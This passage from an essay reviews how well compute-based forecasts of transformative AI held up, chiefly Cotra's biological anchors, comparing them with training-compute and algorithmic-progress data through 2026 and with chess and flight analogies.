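At the 1995 standard, his factors of about 50 for software and over 1,000 for hardware are 1.7 and more than 3 orders of magnitude, so hardware accounts for about two-thirds or more of the improvement. Christiano added that this was true even though investment in software had grown much faster. At the 2015 standard, which the old methods could not reach, software looks far more important.

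Hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* reports from chess experiments that Stockfish on a 1994 desktop chip plays about as well as Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Hippke's follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, estimates the better software's advantage at two to three orders of magnitude of compute, or about ten years of hardware progress.

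Charlie Steiner drew a different lesson from these experiments. A chess program needs exponentially more compute to keep raising its rating at a steady rate. If other kinds of intelligence work the same way, a huge increase in compute may produce only a modest gain in ability, and the size of the increase is weak evidence of what drove progress. He thought better software might change the amount of hardware needed for human-level AI by more than 20 orders of magnitude, and do so much less predictably than hardware improves.

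Shulman replied that new algorithms also do badly on old hardware, which suggests that much software research consists of learning to use bigger machines. Hippke's results partly support this, since neural network chess programs lose more strength on slow computers than older kinds do. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) tested improvements on small versions of GPT and found that some depend on scale and others do not. The scale-independent ones together had the same effect as using up to 3.5 times as much compute. Others made the smallest models worse and caught up with the baseline only as the models grew, so nobody with a small computer in 1990 could have discovered by testing that they were improvements.

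The dispute is therefore partly about which to credit when a method works only on a large machine. Shulman and Xu credit the machine and Kosoy credits the method, but the result needed both. A forecast depends on whether researchers reliably find the method once they have the machine. In flight, Langley had an ample engine by 1903 but still lacked a sound airframe.

### Training runs since 2020

Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 10^23 FLOP, less than the lifetime anchor's 10^24. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*. Developers therefore passed 10^24 between GPT-3 and GPT-4, probably in 2021 or 2022. In February 2025, xAI's Grok 3 became the first model above 10^26. Epoch AI estimates that its successor, Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26, the largest training run in Epoch's published estimates.

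Cotra stated her anchors in terms of 2020 methods, so a fair comparison has to allow for improvements since then. The last column below assumes that methods became three times as efficient every year from mid-2020. The last row is an extrapolation that assumes the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, the average rate since 2020 in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Equivalent with 2020 methods (FLOP) |
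|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | About 10^23 | About 10^23 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^26 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^28 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 10^29 |
| Largest run, if the trend continued | December 2026 | 5 × 10^27 | 6 × 10^30 |

By this reckoning, developers passed Cotra's adjusted lifetime anchor, 10^28, by early 2025 and have nearly reached her short-horizon median of 10^31. The medium-horizon anchor, to which she gave the most weight, is still almost four orders of magnitude away, so developments so far test only the low end of her range.

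Developers have partly tested Kokotajlo's milestone, a network as big as a human brain trained for a human lifetime. They reached its compute, about 10^24 FLOP, by training much smaller networks on much more data. GPT-3 had about 10^11 parameters, while the brain has roughly 10^15 synapses. Transformative AI did not appear as soon as they reached that compute, but Kokotajlo had allowed a few years for working out details. Powered flight came at least nine years after engines had matched the muscle of cruising birds, and a similar delay for AI would last until about 2030.

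### Why Cotra's date was too late

Scott Alexander's 2026 review in Astral Codex Ten relies on a report card by John Crox, who compared the forecasts with Epoch AI's data. Crox examined a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, who had added the effect of AI speeding up AI research to Cotra's approach and moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Both models assumed that effective compute would grow about 3.6 times a year. It actually grew about 10.7 times, because developers had 3.6 times as much compute each year and used it three times as efficiently. Over six years, the error compounds to

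(10.7 ÷ 3.6)^6 ≈ 700

or nearly three orders of magnitude.

The hardware forecasts were good. Cotra's halving time for the price of compute implies that a dollar buys about 32% more compute each year. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. Her estimate of $1 billion for the largest run of 2025 was also roughly right, since Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* puts the cost of the most advanced models in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Both forecasters ignored that training runs were getting longer.

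Most of the error came from the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra's main source was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much compute was needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019, the best method needed 44 times less compute, a halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed halvings every two to three years instead, because she expected progress on transformative AI to be harder than progress on a simple test that many researchers were trying to beat. She warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

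Her adjustment went in the wrong direction, but the original figure was also too low. A halving every 16 months is a gain of about 1.7 times a year, and the gain that followed was threefold. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that results from Hernandez and Brown's method depend heavily on which test and performance level researchers choose. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that measured progress can be ten times as fast on hard tasks as on easy ones.

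Christiano's chess figures show this pattern, since software matters more at the higher standard. AlexNet's performance, like the 1995 championship, was an old standard that early methods could already meet. Kosoy, who objected to comparing algorithms across their ranges, had therefore found a real weakness in the number that later made the forecast inaccurate.

The same arithmetic shows how little the anchors themselves contributed to the error. Starting from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP, effective compute has to grow by a factor of 3 × 10^11 to reach the medium-horizon anchor. The time this takes is

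years = log(3 × 10^11) ÷ log(yearly growth)

or about 21 years at 3.6 times a year and 11 years at 10.7 times. Without moving the anchor, the correction changes the date from about 2041 to about 2031. When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model, it gave 2030. Cotra's own forecast had given less than a 10% chance to dates that early.

Marius Hobbhahn, another AI researcher, had noticed part of the problem in 2022. He expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, and pointed out that her model used fixed numbers for the rate of that progress and the rate at which compute got cheaper. Her estimates of the compute required spanned 17 orders of magnitude, but she included almost no uncertainty about the yearly rates, even though the forecast date is more sensitive to them.

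### Did larger GPT models level off?

Yudkowsky guessed that a brain-sized GPT model would level off not far beyond GPT-3, and might behave like a future GPT-4, "but not much better". This guess has held up poorly, because models have since improved far beyond GPT-4 without, according to Astral Codex Ten, a change of paradigm.

Nobody has trained Cotra's brain-sized model with 2020 methods. It has 3 × 10^14 parameters and would take at least 10^31 FLOP to train, more than any developer has used. Developers have also changed their methods. In September 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The best score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests of ability, has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models without this kind of reasoning.

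The older kind of model therefore kept improving, contrary to Yudkowsky's guess, but at less than half the speed. Whether reasoning models count as a new paradigm depends partly on the definition. Alexander thinks they fall well short of the upheaval Yudkowsky expected, since they are still large neural networks trained by gradient descent. They resemble the Wrights' better propeller more than the discovery of control, because they get much more from the same kind of machine.

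Yudkowsky was more accurate about dates. He expected AI before 2050 because he thought either current methods would succeed quickly or researchers would find better ones. So far, events have followed the first path, which he considered less likely.

Extra compute has not always produced a better model either. Grok 4 learned from more data than any earlier model, but testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' improvements in method. Those rivals had spent heavily on experiments to find the best training methods. This supports the critics, who say that knowledge matters, but also Shulman, because the companies used compute to gain some of that knowledge.

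### What current systems do, and how they differ from people

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures them by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks they can complete. Early systems managed tasks of a few seconds. By December 2026, the best ones often finished software tasks that would take a person a day or more. They also do research. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial contribution. OpenAI's researchers have recently been doubling their use of AI coding agents about every month.

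Alexander takes METR's results as evidence against Cotra's short horizon, since systems that handle tasks of seconds or minutes have not transformed the world. The comparison is loose because Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience in one training example, and a model might learn from short examples and still carry out long tasks. If so, the longer horizons overstate the compute that long tasks require.

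Current systems still learn very differently from people. They train on far more text than anyone could read, and the amount has grown since GPT-3. In image recognition, Epoch AI found that more than 75% of algorithmic progress came from using compute better and a minority from using data better. Developers may now run short of data. A forum analysis, *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, estimates that a leading model of 2028 will need four times as much training data as is available, and one of 2031 fifteen times as much.

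Models also still do most of their learning before release, while a person learns on the job. A system can keep notes or reread earlier work, but that isn't the same as acquiring a skill through practice. Kokotajlo thought the best argument against early transformative AI was that important jobs offer too few examples to learn from. That argument therefore still has some force, but less than it did, because systems that learn inefficiently can already do a great deal of skilled work.

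### How each side can read the record

Kokotajlo and Moravec can argue that compute turned out to be the right variable. Researchers trained large neural networks with far more compute, as Kokotajlo's Shorty recommended, without having to understand the brain first. Highly capable systems appeared within a few years of the lifetime milestone. In his 1998 paper, Moravec expected affordable machines to match the brain in the same decade, the 2020s.

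Critics can answer that a graph of AI's progress against compute would have shown the same thing without a comparison to the brain. The biological comparison was useful only for estimating how much compute human-level AI would need, and its estimates were spread across 17 orders of magnitude. The largest error in Cotra's date also came from the growth of knowledge, which Yudkowsky said nobody could forecast. But that growth has been steady enough for Epoch AI to measure, which weakens his claim that forecasters could never use it.

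Powerful AI systems appeared after compute passed the bottom of the rough range estimated from biology and long before it approached the top. This is only a modest success for using biology to set a rough range, because the range was so wide that the systems were likely to appear within it.

Larger training runs will test the anchors better. Epoch AI estimates that the electricity available to a large data centre in 2030 could support a training run of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP. If methods keep improving threefold a year, that will be equivalent to roughly 6 × 10^32 to 2 × 10^34 FLOP with 2020 methods, just below Cotra's medium-horizon anchor. If transformative AI arrives well before then, her lower anchors will have been the better guides. If developers go far beyond that level without producing transformative AI, their problem will look more like that of Langley, who had plenty of engine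 power but lacked something else.
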